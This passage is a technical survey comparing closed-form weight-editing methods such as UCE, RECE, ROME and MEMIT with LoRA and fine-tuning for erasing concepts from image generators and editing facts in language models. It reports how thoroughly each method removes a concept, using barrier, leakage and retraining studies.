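If training barely changes the weights, a regime called lazy training, an approximate formula for the result can exist. The network's output then changes almost linearly with its weights, so a squared loss becomes a least-squares problem again. Hastie and colleagues explain that gradient descent then converges to the smallest change across all the trained weights that minimizes the loss. That change may differ from an edit confined to one layer, and erasing a concept may require larger changes than the approximation allows.

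General guarantees for LoRA training reveal little about which solution it finds. *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that, for a smooth loss with a lower bound, the smallest gradient encountered in T steps shrinks towards zero at a rate of 1/log T. Halving this bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. The theorem ensures that training reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, but a loss can have many such points.

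### Compressed gradients

Some researchers describe LoRA as a way to compress the gradients of full training. He and Fan (2026), in *LoRA-GA²*, write the update after T steps, apart from a scaling factor, as approximately

ΔW ≈ −s(G₁ + G₂ + … + G_T)A₀ᵀA₀

where s is the step size and G₁, G₂ and so on are the gradients for the full matrix at each step. This extends the calculation for LoRA's first step to the whole run, and holds as long as A stays near its starting value. Zhu and colleagues found signs that it often does. When they trained adapters on a RoBERTa language model, the A matrices resembled each other if they had the same start, even after training on different tasks. The B matrices resembled each other if the task was the same.

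For the one-layer goal with a single input, the first gradient, G₁, already gives the direction of the whole update, because every later gradient is a smaller multiple of it. Here, Steinhardt's comparison between averaging and one gradient step holds throughout training. In a deep network, the direction changes as the weights move, so the first gradient gives a developer only part of the information that training uses.

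He and Fan tested whether the later gradients help. They trained a model's full weights for 64 steps, recorded the gradients, restored the original weights and started the adapter from the main directions of the averaged gradients. On five language-understanding tasks, the resulting adapters scored 0.85 points higher on average than LoRA-GA, an earlier method that uses only gradients at the original weights. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the later gradients, because they also gave different layers different ranks.

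### Similar scores from different weights

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the weights of models that had learned the same task by each method. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a singular value that gives its strength. They checked whether the ten strongest directions in each trained matrix resembled any direction in the original matrix, and called a direction that resembled none of them an intruder dimension.

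LoRA produced intruder dimensions and full fine-tuning almost never did, although the models performed similarly. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a small RoBERTa model scored 87.5% after full fine-tuning and 87.0% with a rank-8 adapter. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, intruders appeared at ranks up to 256, but an adapter of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics had none. The contrast was weaker for code, where the two methods produced similar numbers of intruders when the count included directions beyond the ten strongest.

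The researchers took a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics and reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Test accuracy fell by only 0.1%, so most of that strength was unnecessary for the task. The reduction also removed a third of the forgetting, meaning the increase in the model's loss on text like its original training data.

Both methods in this study use gradient training, on tasks that involve learning rather than erasure. The study shows that the form of the trainable update can change the solution, but it doesn't measure how far an erasing adapter ends up from the closed-form edit. A projection edit only removes part of a matrix's output, so it can't raise any singular value and can't add a strong new direction in the same way. In the toy example, the adapter with a frozen A raises the largest singular value from 1 to 1.67, while the closed-form edit leaves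 it at 1.

Training settings strongly affected the number of intruders. Higher learning rates (the step sizes of training) led to more intruders and more forgetting, with no clear relation to test accuracy. Freezing A with equal singular values and training only B sharply reduced the number of intruders. In the toy example, freezing A made the update larger, but that adapter had rank one, and an adapter of higher rank can spread its update over many directions. Five random seeds gave almost the same number of intruders, but the weights may still differ, because the count ignores which way the new directions point.

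The model's earlier training may matter as well. *VeFA* (2025) reports intruders in a larger RoBERTa model on six tasks. There were more of them on the three tasks where training started from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI. The paper suggests this starting point as the likely reason, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, explain why the two kinds of training differ. They calculate how strong an update's leading direction must be before an intruder appears, using only the original matrix's singular values and assuming that the update points in a random direction. Across 18 adapters, the prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82% of matrices. This alone is weak evidence, because guessing each adapter's median threshold for all its matrices did equally well. But the median has to be measured from the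 trained adapter, and it can't show which matrices are most at risk. When a matrix with intruders was paired with one without, the calculation ranked the one with intruders as more at risk in 89% of pairs.

In two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, full fine-tuning spread its update over roughly 350 to 390 directions, and its strongest new direction was 100 to 200 times too weak to become an intruder. LoRA concentrated a similar amount of change in far fewer directions. Whether a concentrated update creates an intruder also depends on its direction. When Xie and Alanwar built artificial updates of equal norm, a concentrated update in a random direction created an intruder in every matrix they tested, but one along the matrix's existing strong directions created none.

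They also retrained a rank-256 adapter for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the same mathematics data at half the learning rate. The share of matrices with intruders fell from 91% to 27%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose by 1.12 instead of 4.71, and accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 64.6% to 68.8%. Halving the learning rate made little difference on the Qwen model, whose adapter was already well below the threshold.

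## How much optimisation do training-free methods contain?

Some methods called closed-form or training-free use no gradients. Others run gradient descent thousands of times and then apply a formula to the results, so the label applies only to the step that sets the final weights.

"Optimisation-free" is inaccurate even for the simplest methods. UCE's formula gives the weights that minimise a sum of squared errors, so it solves an optimisation problem in one step. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses "training-free" broadly, for any method that changes a model's behaviour without fine-tuning, including those that alter activations at run time and leave the weights unchanged. It is more informative to ask where a method uses gradients, which can help to choose the direction, target or strength of an edit, or the weights themselves.

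### Formulas without gradients

The projection edit and UCE don't use gradients, but the developer still has to choose the examples or words that define the concept, the layers to edit and, for UCE, the weight given to preservation. The developer can also test different edit strengths in each layer to find the best ones, which optimises a few numbers without gradients.

RECE, which Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced, applies formulas repeatedly. It starts with a UCE edit that maps an unwanted embedding c to a harmless one. It then looks for a trace of the concept, meaning another embedding c′ that makes the edited matrices produce what the original ones produced for c. The best c′ minimises

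Σ over matrices of ‖W_new c′ − W_old c‖² + λ‖c′‖²

This is another least-squares problem, and its solution is

c′ = (λI + Σ W_newᵀW_new)⁻¹ (Σ W_newᵀW_old) c

RECE then erases c′ with the UCE formula, looks for a new trace in the result, and repeats.

The Snoopy example shows why traces remain. When the developer preserved both "dog" and "cartoon", UCE changed W from [[2, 0], [0, 1]] to [[4/3, −2/3], [0, 1]]. The edited matrix still produces the original "Snoopy" output, (2, 1), when given the embedding (2, 1), which is "Snoopy" plus an extra "cartoon". Erasing this trace with the same preserve list gives [[4/9, −10/9], [0, 1]]. Only the much longer embedding (7, 1) then restores the original output, but the first coordinate of the output for "cartoon" has fallen from 2 originally to 1.33 after the first edit and 0.44 after the second. In a real image generator, one embedding has to work for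 many matrices, so there may be no embedding that restores all the original outputs exactly.

The term λ‖c′‖² limits this kind of damage by penalising long traces. Gong and colleagues prove that erasing a trace of length zero would leave the matrix unchanged. They also found that without the term, the edited model drew unrelated concepts poorly.

RECE never runs a backward pass, but the images the model generates still influence the edit. To choose the number of rounds for erasing explicit content, Gong and colleagues generated an image from each new trace and checked whether the concept appeared. They used three rounds because the concept no longer appeared after that and more rounds would have damaged the model. They used one round for artists' styles.

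Descriptions of RECE conflict over whether it involves fine-tuning. Its paper says it needs no additional fine-tuning, but also that it finds new embeddings "during fine-tuning". Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, list it under weight editing. Kim and Qi list it under closed-form editing but say it integrates adversarial fine-tuning. Carter (2025), in *TRACE*, describes it as a closed-form starting point followed by fine-tuning with an adversarial loss. This doesn't match the algorithm, which uses a formula for every update. But the comparison with adversarial training is reasonable, because RECE alternates between finding a weakness and removing it.

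The term "closed-form" is also less informative when a method repeats its edit. Gradient descent repeats a formula too, replacing the weights W with W − sG at each step, where s is the step size and G is the gradient. RECE differs because each of its steps solves a least-squares problem exactly, whereas a gradient step only moves the weights a short way towards lower loss. RECE also uses no gradient information about how the layers after cross-attention will respond.

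### Formulas with a target found by gradient descent

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes single facts in a language model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the output matrix of a feed-forward component as a memory. An input vector k, the key, represents a subject such as the Space Needle, and the output vector v, the value, represents the information retrieved about it. To change the Space Needle's stored location from Seattle to Paris, the developer has to make the matrix return a new v for the same k.

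The group chose where to edit without gradients. They ran the model on a factual prompt, ran it again with noise added to the subject's embeddings, and restored individual activations from the first run to see which ones brought the right answer back. Feed-forward components in the middle layers had a large effect at the last token (word or piece of a word) of the subject's name. They chose layer 18 of the 48 layers in GPT-2 XL. They obtained k by averaging the component's internal activations over several texts that end with the subject.

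Gradients enter when ROME chooses v. The developer substitutes a trial vector for the component's output at the subject's last token and adjusts it by gradient descent, for at most 20 steps, until the model predicts "Paris". A second term in the loss discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains the same kind of thing. The weights stay frozen throughout this search. The edit is then

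W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk)/(kᵀC⁻¹k)

This rank-one update makes W′k equal v exactly. C, estimated from 100,000 activations on Wikipedia text, measures how strongly the coordinates of ordinary keys vary together. Including C in the update reduces its effect on inputs that the model uses often.

For instance, let W be [[2, 0], [0, 1]] and k be (0.6, 0.8). The old output is then (1.2, 0.8). Let the target be (0, 0.8), and suppose the average squared size of ordinary keys is 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, with no correlation between them. ROME's update is then [[−0.25, −1.32], [0, 0]]. Leaving out C would give [[−0.72, −0.96], [0, 0]]. Both updates produce the target output for k, but ROME's causes about a third less average squared change in the output for ordinary keys.

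In LoRA's notation, B = Λ and A = (C⁻¹k)ᵀ. A is fixed before the search begins, so choosing v determines B. ROME is therefore close to training a rank-one adapter with a frozen A. SuPLoRA also trains an adapter with a frozen A, but at a higher rank. In GPT-2 XL, gradient descent sets the 1,600 numbers in v, and a formula gives the 6,400 numbers in A. One difference is that ROME's search changes the output at a single position in the text, whereas an adapter acts at every position during training. The search therefore can't measure side effects at other positions, and ROME relies on C to limit them.

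MEMIT extends ROME to thousands of facts. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replace the exact requirement W′k = v with least squares. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that thousands of exact requirements would probably conflict or severely damage the model. If the columns of K₁ are the keys to edit and the columns of R are the differences between the target outputs and the current ones, the update is

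ΔW = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the covariance of ordinary keys, scaled by a weight λ, and it does the same job as UCE's preserve list. MEMIT's formula has the same structure as UCE's, but UCE gets its targets by applying the original matrix to a replacement word, while MEMIT uses gradient descent to find a target for each fact at the last of the several layers it edits.

It then spreads the required change across those layers, of which there are six in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. The update to the first layer is meant to supply a sixth of the change, the update to the second a fifth of what remains, and so on, until the last must supply all that remains. If every update succeeds, each layer contributes a sixth. As in Kim and colleagues' projection edit, the developer recomputes the activations after each update.

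The gradient search is a substantial part of the procedure. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) allowed up to 25 gradient steps per fact, or up to 250,000 steps for 10,000 facts. Editing that many facts in GPT-J took about nine hours in total. According to *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025), ROME, MEMIT and the related method PMET all have an optimisation stage, which finds an ideal internal state, and a spreading stage, which changes the weights to produce it.

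AlphaEdit changes only the second stage. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, wanted to avoid MEMIT's compromise between writing new facts and preserving old ones. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts to preserve as the columns of a matrix K₀ and require that ΔW K₀ = 0. The update can then respond only to directions in which the preserved keys have no component, which together form the null space. They build a matrix P that projects onto this space and use ΔW P as the update, so that

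(W + ΔW P)K₀ = WK₀

In two dimensions, suppose (1, 0) is a key to preserve and k is again (0.6, 0.8). The update may respond only to the second coordinate, which is 0.8 for k, so it must be 1.25 times as large as the smallest unrestricted update that changes the output for k by the same amount. Kim and colleagues' projection edit had the same factor when it protected a direction in a matrix's output, whereas AlphaEdit protects directions in the input. If k were a multiple of (1, 0), AlphaEdit could not change the output for k at all.

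With 100,000 real keys, hardly any direction is completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ, which measures how much the keys use it, is at most 0.01. The proof of preservation assumes eigenvalues of exactly zero, so in practice the protection is approximate and depends on this cut-off. AlphaEdit also still finds its targets by gradient search, taking 20 or 25 steps depending on the model.

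These methods write new facts, so a developer using them to erase a concept would have to decide what the model should output instead. It would also be unclear which key to choose for refusal or long-windedness, because neither is a fact about a subject.

### Trained adapters merged by a formula

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed MACE (Mass Concept Erasure) to remove up to 100 concepts from an image generator. It uses formulas before and after gradient training.

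Lu and colleagues' method begins with a least-squares weight edit that targets the words around the concept's name. A text encoder mixes information between words, so in "Snoopy on a beach" the embedding of "beach" carries some information about Snoopy. Lu and colleagues could still generate a puppy after replacing the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt. Their formula therefore maps "beach" in the Snoopy prompt to the output for "beach" in a prompt where "dog" replaces "Snoopy", but does not remap the name itself.

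MACE then uses gradient training to deal with the name. It trains one LoRA adapter per concept on eight generated pictures, using the attention loss that SuPLoRA later adopted. The training concentrates on later denoising steps because the early ones only form a rough outline, which many concepts can share. Changing the early steps to remove one celebrity called Paul could affect pictures of other Pauls.

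Finally, MACE merges the adapters with a formula. It records the matrix's outputs for each concept with that concept's adapter applied, then finds the single matrix that comes closest to producing all of them, with a second term to preserve other concepts. A weighted average would weaken the adapters, since with 100 adapters and equal weights each would keep only 1% of its strength. Lu and colleagues found that averaging reduced erasure because the adapters interfered with one another. *Mosaic* applies MACE's merging rule to the linear layers of a newer image generator.

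In MACE, gradients set the weights of the adapters, and a formula sets the weights of the finished model. Lu and colleagues call it a fine-tuning framework, and Choi and colleagues also class it as fine-tuning. Kim and Qi list it under closed-form editing, while *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) puts it under inference-based approaches, although MACE permanently changes the weights. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for concept erasure, classes both MACE and ESD as closed-form editing, even though ESD sets its weights by gradient training alone.

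### Adapters that start from a formula

Other researchers approach the boundary from LoRA's side. Das, Park and colleagues (2025), in *ConsNoTrainLoRA*, calculate starting values for both A and B from the model's weights and its activations on the new data. They make simplifying assumptions about how those activations relate to the ones from the model's original training. One version gives

W_start = W(XXᵀ)⁺

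where the columns of X are activations on the new data and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which also works when a matrix has no ordinary inverse. If XXᵀ is [[2, 0], [0, 0.5]], the formula halves the weights on the first input coordinate and doubles those on the second. The method then averages such estimates with the original weights, subtracts W, and splits the strongest directions of the difference into B and A. It can also use the strength of these directions to decide how much rank each layer should get.

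Das and colleagues call their assumptions rough and use the formula only to find a good starting point. From there, they used ordinary gradient training to teach an image generator new subjects over 1,000 steps. They also describe related methods for choosing a starting point. PiSSA and OLoRA compute it from the original weights alone, EVA computes A from activations and leaves B at zero, and CorDA combines weights with activations.

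These methods teach a model something new, but the same procedure could also erase a concept. A developer could set B = −r and A = rᵀW, which is the projection edit, and then train the adapter. With no training steps, the result would be a closed-form edit, and each step could move it away from the formula. Any rule about how many steps turn the edit into fine-tuning would be arbitrary.

### Is the category worth keeping?

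| Method | What a formula computes | What gradient descent finds |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, UCE | The new weights | Nothing |
| RECE | The remaining traces and the new weights | Nothing |
| ROME | The input side of the update and the new weights | The target output |
| MEMIT, AlphaEdit | The new weights in several layers | A target for each fact |
| MACE | The first edit and the merged weights | One adapter per concept |
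| ConsNoTrainLoRA | The adapter's starting values | The finished adapter |

How sharply closed-form edits differ from trained ones depends on the definition of "closed-form". If it means that the last step is a formula, MACE qualifies, and so could any other trained edit, since least squares can reproduce a trained matrix from its outputs.

A sharper test is whether the method ever runs a backward pass. Projection, UCE and RECE do not. Although ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit set the model's weights by formula, they do run one, as do MACE and LoRA. The test reflects a real difference in the information used, because ROME's target depends on how the later layers respond, while UCE's target is only one matrix's output for another word. But the test misses information about the model's output that a method gets without a backward pass. RECE's developers chose the number of rounds by looking at finished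 pictures, and a search over strengths also uses the model's output. These choices set only a few numbers, whereas gradients set 1,600 per fact for ROME in GPT-2 XL and 131,072 for a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096-wide matrix.

Keeping a category for methods without a backward pass is useful in practice. The developer doesn't have to store activations for computing gradients, and no learning rate, random starting point or order of training examples affects the result. RECE finishes in about three seconds. MEMIT lacks much of this simplicity. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* lists a learning rate, a step limit, a weight decay, a penalty on changed predictions and a cap on the size of the target change, as well as λ, which it sets to 15,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for a LLaMA model.

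A formula can also make an edit easier to inspect. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of ROME's update to identify which layer was edited. A rank-one adapter has the same form, but someone has to work out what its factors, B and A, represent after training. In a projection edit, the developer knows what both factors mean before making the change, because r is a difference between two averages and rᵀW is the part of the matrix that writes along r. ROME falls in between, because its key has a known meaning but its value is whatever vector made the model give the right answer.

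## Which kind removes a visual concept more thoroughly?

In most tests on image generators, fine-tuning with ESD removes a concept more thoroughly than UCE's least-squares edit. But RECE, which also computes its weights by formula, beats ESD in several of the same tests, and LoRA-based methods range from far more thorough than UCE to less thorough. The choice between a formula and training seems to matter less than the objective, the layers that change and the size of the change.

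### How far away is the concept?

An edited model that draws no parachute when asked for one may still draw one for a differently worded prompt, or once in every hundred tries. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, therefore measures how much an edited model's predictions must be changed before the concept reappears. The weights and the prompt stay fixed. Zhu adds a small push to the model's prediction at each denoising step, and uses gradient descent to search for the smallest series of pushes that ends in a picture of the concept. The size of a series is half the sum of the squared lengths of its pushes, each weighted by the length of its step. Zhu calls the smallest size the barrier.

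In theory, the barrier equals −log P, where P is the probability that the model produces the concept without any push. A one-dimensional example shows why the two are related. Suppose the model's output is a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the concept counts as present above some threshold. The barrier to pushing the output from 0 to 3 is 3²/2 = 4.5, and the barrier to pushing it to 6 is 18. Without a push, the number exceeds 3 about once in 740 draws and 6 about once in a billion.

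For real image generators, the barrier is only useful for ranking models. One UCE model had a barrier of 156 for parachutes, which would correspond to a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸, yet a classifier found parachutes in 21.4% of its pictures. The search finds pushes that work, but not the smallest ones. When Zhu ran it 2.5 times as long, barriers fell by roughly 40% to 50% but their order stayed the same, so Zhu makes claims only about ranks.

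The search could also end in a picture that one image-recognition model wrongly identifies as showing the concept. The main version of the barrier therefore requires two such models, CLIP and DINOv2, to recognise the concept in the picture.

### ESD against UCE

Zhu measured barriers for 31 erased versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4, covering eight art styles and five kinds of object. Five versions used ESD, 13 used UCE and 13 used Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the image at run time without changing the weights. When judged using only CLIP, the average barrier was 258 for ESD, 146 for UCE and 4 for Safe Latent Diffusion.

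Zhu reports the two-judge barrier for the five ESD models and eight of the UCE models. The median was 210 for ESD and 116 for UCE. The search produced a picture in which both judges recognised the concept for all eight UCE models, but for only two of the five ESD models. For the other three, Zhu recorded the value from the best failed attempt, so their true barriers are probably higher.

Other figures suggest a smaller gap. The methods nearly tied on two of the art styles. When Zhu repeated the comparison with different numbers of denoising steps, ESD's average stayed ahead, but only by 32 to 42. For comparison, restarting the search can change a single model's barrier by 8 to 38.

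Zhu then generated 1,500 pictures from each model with ordinary prompts to check whether the barrier predicts what users would see. Leakage is the share of pictures in which a separate detector finds the concept. This part of the study includes ESD for only one concept, nudity, which is a standard test case for erasure. The indirect prompts in the last column are the 931 prompts in the sexual category of a public benchmark, and they don't ask for nudity explicitly.

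| Model | Barrier | Leakage, explicit prompts | Leakage, indirect prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 0 | 88.2% | 19.7% |
| UCE | 3.9 | 16.4% | 9.9% |
| ESD | 75.5 | 9.8% | 1.9% |
| RECE | 224.5 | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The gap between UCE and ESD is too large to be sampling error. The 95% intervals for explicit prompts run from 14.6% to 18.4% for UCE and from 8.3% to 11.4% for ESD. With a second detector, the figures were 20.2% for UCE and 3.5% for ESD. But this comparison covers only one UCE model and one ESD model. Across the concepts with leakage figures, Zhu could compare 18 pairs of methods that had erased the same concept. In every pair, the method with the higher barrier leaked less. Eleven of those pairs include Safe Latent Diffusion, which hardly erases anything, so only seven test the barrier on weight edits alone.

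Damage to the model does not explain ESD's higher barrier. On unrelated prompts, ESD's pictures matched the text almost as well as the original model's, scoring 0.259 against 0.262 for both the original model and UCE. ESD's pictures drifted slightly further from the originals than UCE's, with an average similarity of 0.78 compared with 0.84. FID, a distance between two sets of pictures, was 53.8 for ESD and 46.2 for UCE, but a related measure that corrects for small samples was about zero for both.

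### RECE and the repaired model

A simple reading of the ESD and UCE results is that training reaches deeper into the model than a formula can. RECE is hard to fit into that reading. It uses UCE's formula on the same matrices and never runs a backward pass, yet it leaked a seventh as much as ESD on explicit prompts. Its advantage over UCE also held for objects:

- Church: leakage of 85.9% with UCE and 7.0% with RECE
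- Garbage truck: 76.7% and 1.3%
- Parachute: 21.4% and 1.3%

On these three objects, RECE's average barrier was 277, compared with 107 for UCE, probably because RECE's extra rounds erase the traces that UCE leaves. On nudity, switching from UCE to RECE, which is also a closed-form method, reduced leakage by a factor of 12, while switching from UCE to ESD reduced it by a factor of 1.7.

Zhu also repaired a UCE model by using UCE's formula to erase more prompt embeddings. Zhu found these embeddings by matching them to pictures in which nudity had leaked through and to the picture at the end of the series of pushes that took the least effort. Leakage had been 16.2% before the repair. Afterwards there was none in 1,500 fresh samples, which puts the true rate below about 0.25%. The barrier rose from about 0 to 245. A longer search found a lower value of 121, still above ESD's 75.5.

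Gradient descent found both the pushes and the embeddings, so the repair is closed-form only in the sense that ROME is. It shows that a least-squares edit to UCE's few matrices can remove the leakage that ordinary sampling detects, but not that a developer could find the right edit without gradients.

In Zhu's control experiments, erasing ten random directions with the same formula reduced the UCE model's leakage to 1.4%, so most of the improvement did not depend on choosing the right embeddings. Erasing the concept's name a second time reduced it only to 7.1%, and erasing a single trace of the kind RECE is designed to find raised it to 87.2%. The choice of directions mattered more for two other models. A UCE model edited to remove golf balls still leaked them about 81% of the time, which random directions lowered to 53.8% and the chosen ones to 4.1%. On RECE's church model, random directions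 raised leakage from 7.1% to 8.8%, while the chosen ones lowered it to 2.1%. This last edit, using the chosen directions, also changed unrelated pictures considerably, with an FID of 89, and missed two of the four targets Zhu had set in advance.

The success of random directions suggests that an edit's size may matter as well as its direction. Zhu also predicted leakage from the distance between the old and new key and value matrices, which put 18 of 19 pairs in the right order, about as good as the barrier's 18 of 18. ESD may therefore beat UCE partly because it changes the weights more. Zhu did not compare the two methods using edits of equal size.

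UCE and ESD differ in more than training. UCE's nudity edit gave one phrase the output of an empty prompt, while the leakage test used four differently worded prompts. ESD trains toward a target past the prediction for an empty prompt. The label on the ESD weights suggests they are the ESD-x version, which trains the whole cross-attention layers, whereas UCE changes only their key and value matrices. Since ESD does not use adapters, Zhu's comparison includes no LoRA method. To isolate the effect of training, someone would have to train an adapter on UCE's objective, in the same matrices, and measure both barriers.

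### Avoiding a concept or losing it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which an edited model can fail to draw a concept. With avoidance, the prompt no longer leads to the concept, but the model could still draw it. With destruction, the model becomes less likely to draw the concept under any circumstances, so only destruction would count as thorough removal.

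They tested seven methods on ten kinds of object and three art styles, again in Stable Diffusion v1.4, and tried to bring each concept back in several ways. In one test, a gradient search finds a new embedding that makes the edited model draw the concept. In another, a search finds an adversarial prompt, meaning text chosen to get around the edit. In a third, the original model does the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finishes the picture. The noise test adds extra random noise at every step, runs the model several times and keeps the picture closest to the concept. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept.

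| Test | UCE | RECE | ESD-x | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's name in the prompt | 4.4% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| New embedding | 71.2% | 58.2% | 65.9% | 31.8% |
| Adversarial prompt | 26.8% | 7.2% | 21.0% | 16.6% |
| Finishing a started picture | 62.1% | 45.4% | 54.8% | 36.9% |
| Extra noise | 21.9% | 13.0% | 30.7% | 27.7% |

All four methods appear to work when the prompt simply names the concept. The other tests often bring the concept back, and no method does best on all of them. ESD-u holds up best against new embeddings and partly generated images, and RECE against adversarial prompts and extra noise.

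Two comparisons help separate the effect of training from the effect of layer choice. UCE and ESD-x both change the cross-attention layers, UCE by formula and ESD-x by training. ESD-x does slightly better than UCE on four tests and clearly worse on the noise test. ESD-x and ESD-u use the same loss and kind of training but change different layers, and the new-embedding test brings the concept back about twice as often in ESD-x as in ESD-u. In that test, the choice of layers mattered much more than the choice between a formula and training.

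The test with pictures started by the original model suggests why. An edit to cross-attention changes how the prompt affects the picture but leaves most of the layers that draw it unchanged. If the original model has already sketched a church, those layers can finish it with little help from the prompt. The original model produced a recognisable concept in 78.0% of pictures and the UCE-edited model did so in 62.1%, so most of the ability remained. ESD-u, which changes the layers outside cross-attention, had a rate of 36.9%.

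Lu and colleagues classify UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u as methods that make a model avoid a concept rather than lose it. In the conference version of their paper, they conclude that most existing methods work this way. Because UCE is a closed-form edit and the two ESD variants are trained, the distinction between avoiding and losing a concept doesn't match the distinction between formulas and training.

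However, the methods that came closest to destroying the concept all use training. One was gradient ascent, which trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely. After this training, the concept appeared in only 0.6% of pictures, even with a new embedding. As Lu and colleagues strengthened the edit, the model's replacement for the concept became consistent, while ESD's replacements varied. They take this as a sign that gradient ascent leaves the effect of the prompt intact but removes the model's ability to draw what the prompt describes.

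No closed-form method in the study removed concepts nearly as thoroughly as gradient ascent. But the classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only 52.2% of the gradient-ascent model's pictures, compared with 75.0% for UCE and 70.4% for ESD-u. STEREO, which combines a search for adversarial prompts with fine-tuning, had similar results, scoring 6.3% on the new-embedding test and 52.8% on unrelated concepts. In these cases, training made more thorough removal possible but did much more damage to unrelated concepts.

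The noise test and Zhu's barrier measure nearly the same thing, because both leave the prompt unchanged and disturb the denoising steps. RECE resists better than UCE in both. The results conflict for ESD, which has a higher barrier than UCE in Zhu's study but returns to the concept more often under extra noise. The type of disturbance may explain the difference, since Zhu's disturbances push toward the concept and the noise is random. The two studies also used different concepts, and Zhu tested only a few ESD models.

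*ErasureBench* (2026) also found that both methods can fail on perturbed inputs. ESD and UCE each reproduced the erased concept more than half the time for classes such as bird, cat, deer and truck.

### Can brief retraining bring it back?

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, reasoned that a model that has really lost a concept should not recover it after a little training. They erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with ESD and with UCE, then retrained each edited model in two ways. The first reversed ESD's loss for about 200 steps to push the model towards the concept. The second used 500 steps of DreamBooth, a standard method for teaching an image generator a new subject from a few example pictures.

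| Average accuracy of a classifier on the object | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| After erasure | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| After reversed ESD training | 76.7% | 48.8% |
| After DreamBooth | 47.0% | 58.3% |

Before retraining, ESD was clearly the more thorough method for objects. UCE failed mainly on two of the ten objects, golf balls (68.5%) and churches (25.0%), and averaged 2.4% on the other eight. The methods were close on five painters' styles. The similarity between the pictures and a description of the style averaged 0.093 after ESD and 0.100 after UCE, down from slightly more than 0.2.

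Which models recover more of the concept depends on how they are retrained. Reversed ESD training restored the ESD models completely and the UCE models only partly. (Liu and Zhang's text gives 59.0% for UCE, but the ten results in their table average 48.8%.) DreamBooth restored more in the UCE models than in the ESD models. Reversed ESD training may have worked better on the ESD models simply because they were trained with the loss it reverses. In a timing test with one object, either kind of retraining took less than seven minutes on one graphics card.

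Liu and Zhang conclude that both methods suppress concepts without eliminating them. The retraining results alone are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because DreamBooth can also teach a model things it has never seen. For Rembrandt's style, DreamBooth raised the ESD model's similarity score to 0.870, far above the original model's 0.186, so it must have taught the model more than ESD had removed. A stronger test would measure whether an edited model learns the concept faster than a model that had never learned it.

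Published rates for the same method also vary too much to compare across studies. Zhu found churches in 85.9% of a UCE-edited model's pictures, whereas Liu and Zhang report 25.0%. Zhu uses a lenient standard, counting a picture if "church" is among the classifier's five best guesses, and the two studies may also have used different UCE settings.

### Newer and faster image generators

All these results come from Stable Diffusion v1.4, the model most of the methods were designed for. Ziv and Sharif tested erasure of nudity on five newer models from the Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux families, including three that need only a few denoising steps. Unlike Zhu's study, theirs includes two LoRA-based methods, EraseAnything and their own DICE. It also includes SPEED, a closed-form method that refines UCE to make its edits more precise. They ran SPEED and DICE only on the few-step models. The table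 shows the share of pictures from 1,000 explicit prompts that NudeNet flagged. Zhu's main leakage figures use the same detector.

| Method | SD3.5 Large | Flux Dev | SD3.5 Turbo (few-step) | Flux SCFM (few-step) | Flux Schnell (few-step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 24.3% | 25.6% | 32.3% | 32.8% | 23.5% |
| UCE (closed-form) | 18.5% | 21.1% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 18.2% |
| SPEED (closed-form) | | | 28.9% | 30.8% | 21.0% |
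| ESD (fine-tuning) | 8.2% | 5.7% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 17.9% |
| EraseAnything (LoRA) | 14.8% | 8.2% | 29.9% | 16.3% | 16.1% |
| DICE (LoRA) | | | 3.2% | 5.3% | 4.6% |

ESD beat UCE on all five models, though on Flux Schnell the two were almost equal. A second detector gave the same ranking on every model. These results are the most consistent evidence that ESD removes more than UCE, and they cover architectures that Zhu did not test.

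The results for LoRA are much less consistent. EraseAnything beat UCE on four of the five models according to NudeNet, but on only two according to the second detector. On SD3.5 Turbo, EraseAnything hardly worked, while DICE, which also trains adapters, cut the rate to about a tenth of the original. The two LoRA methods differed more from each other there than either did from UCE.

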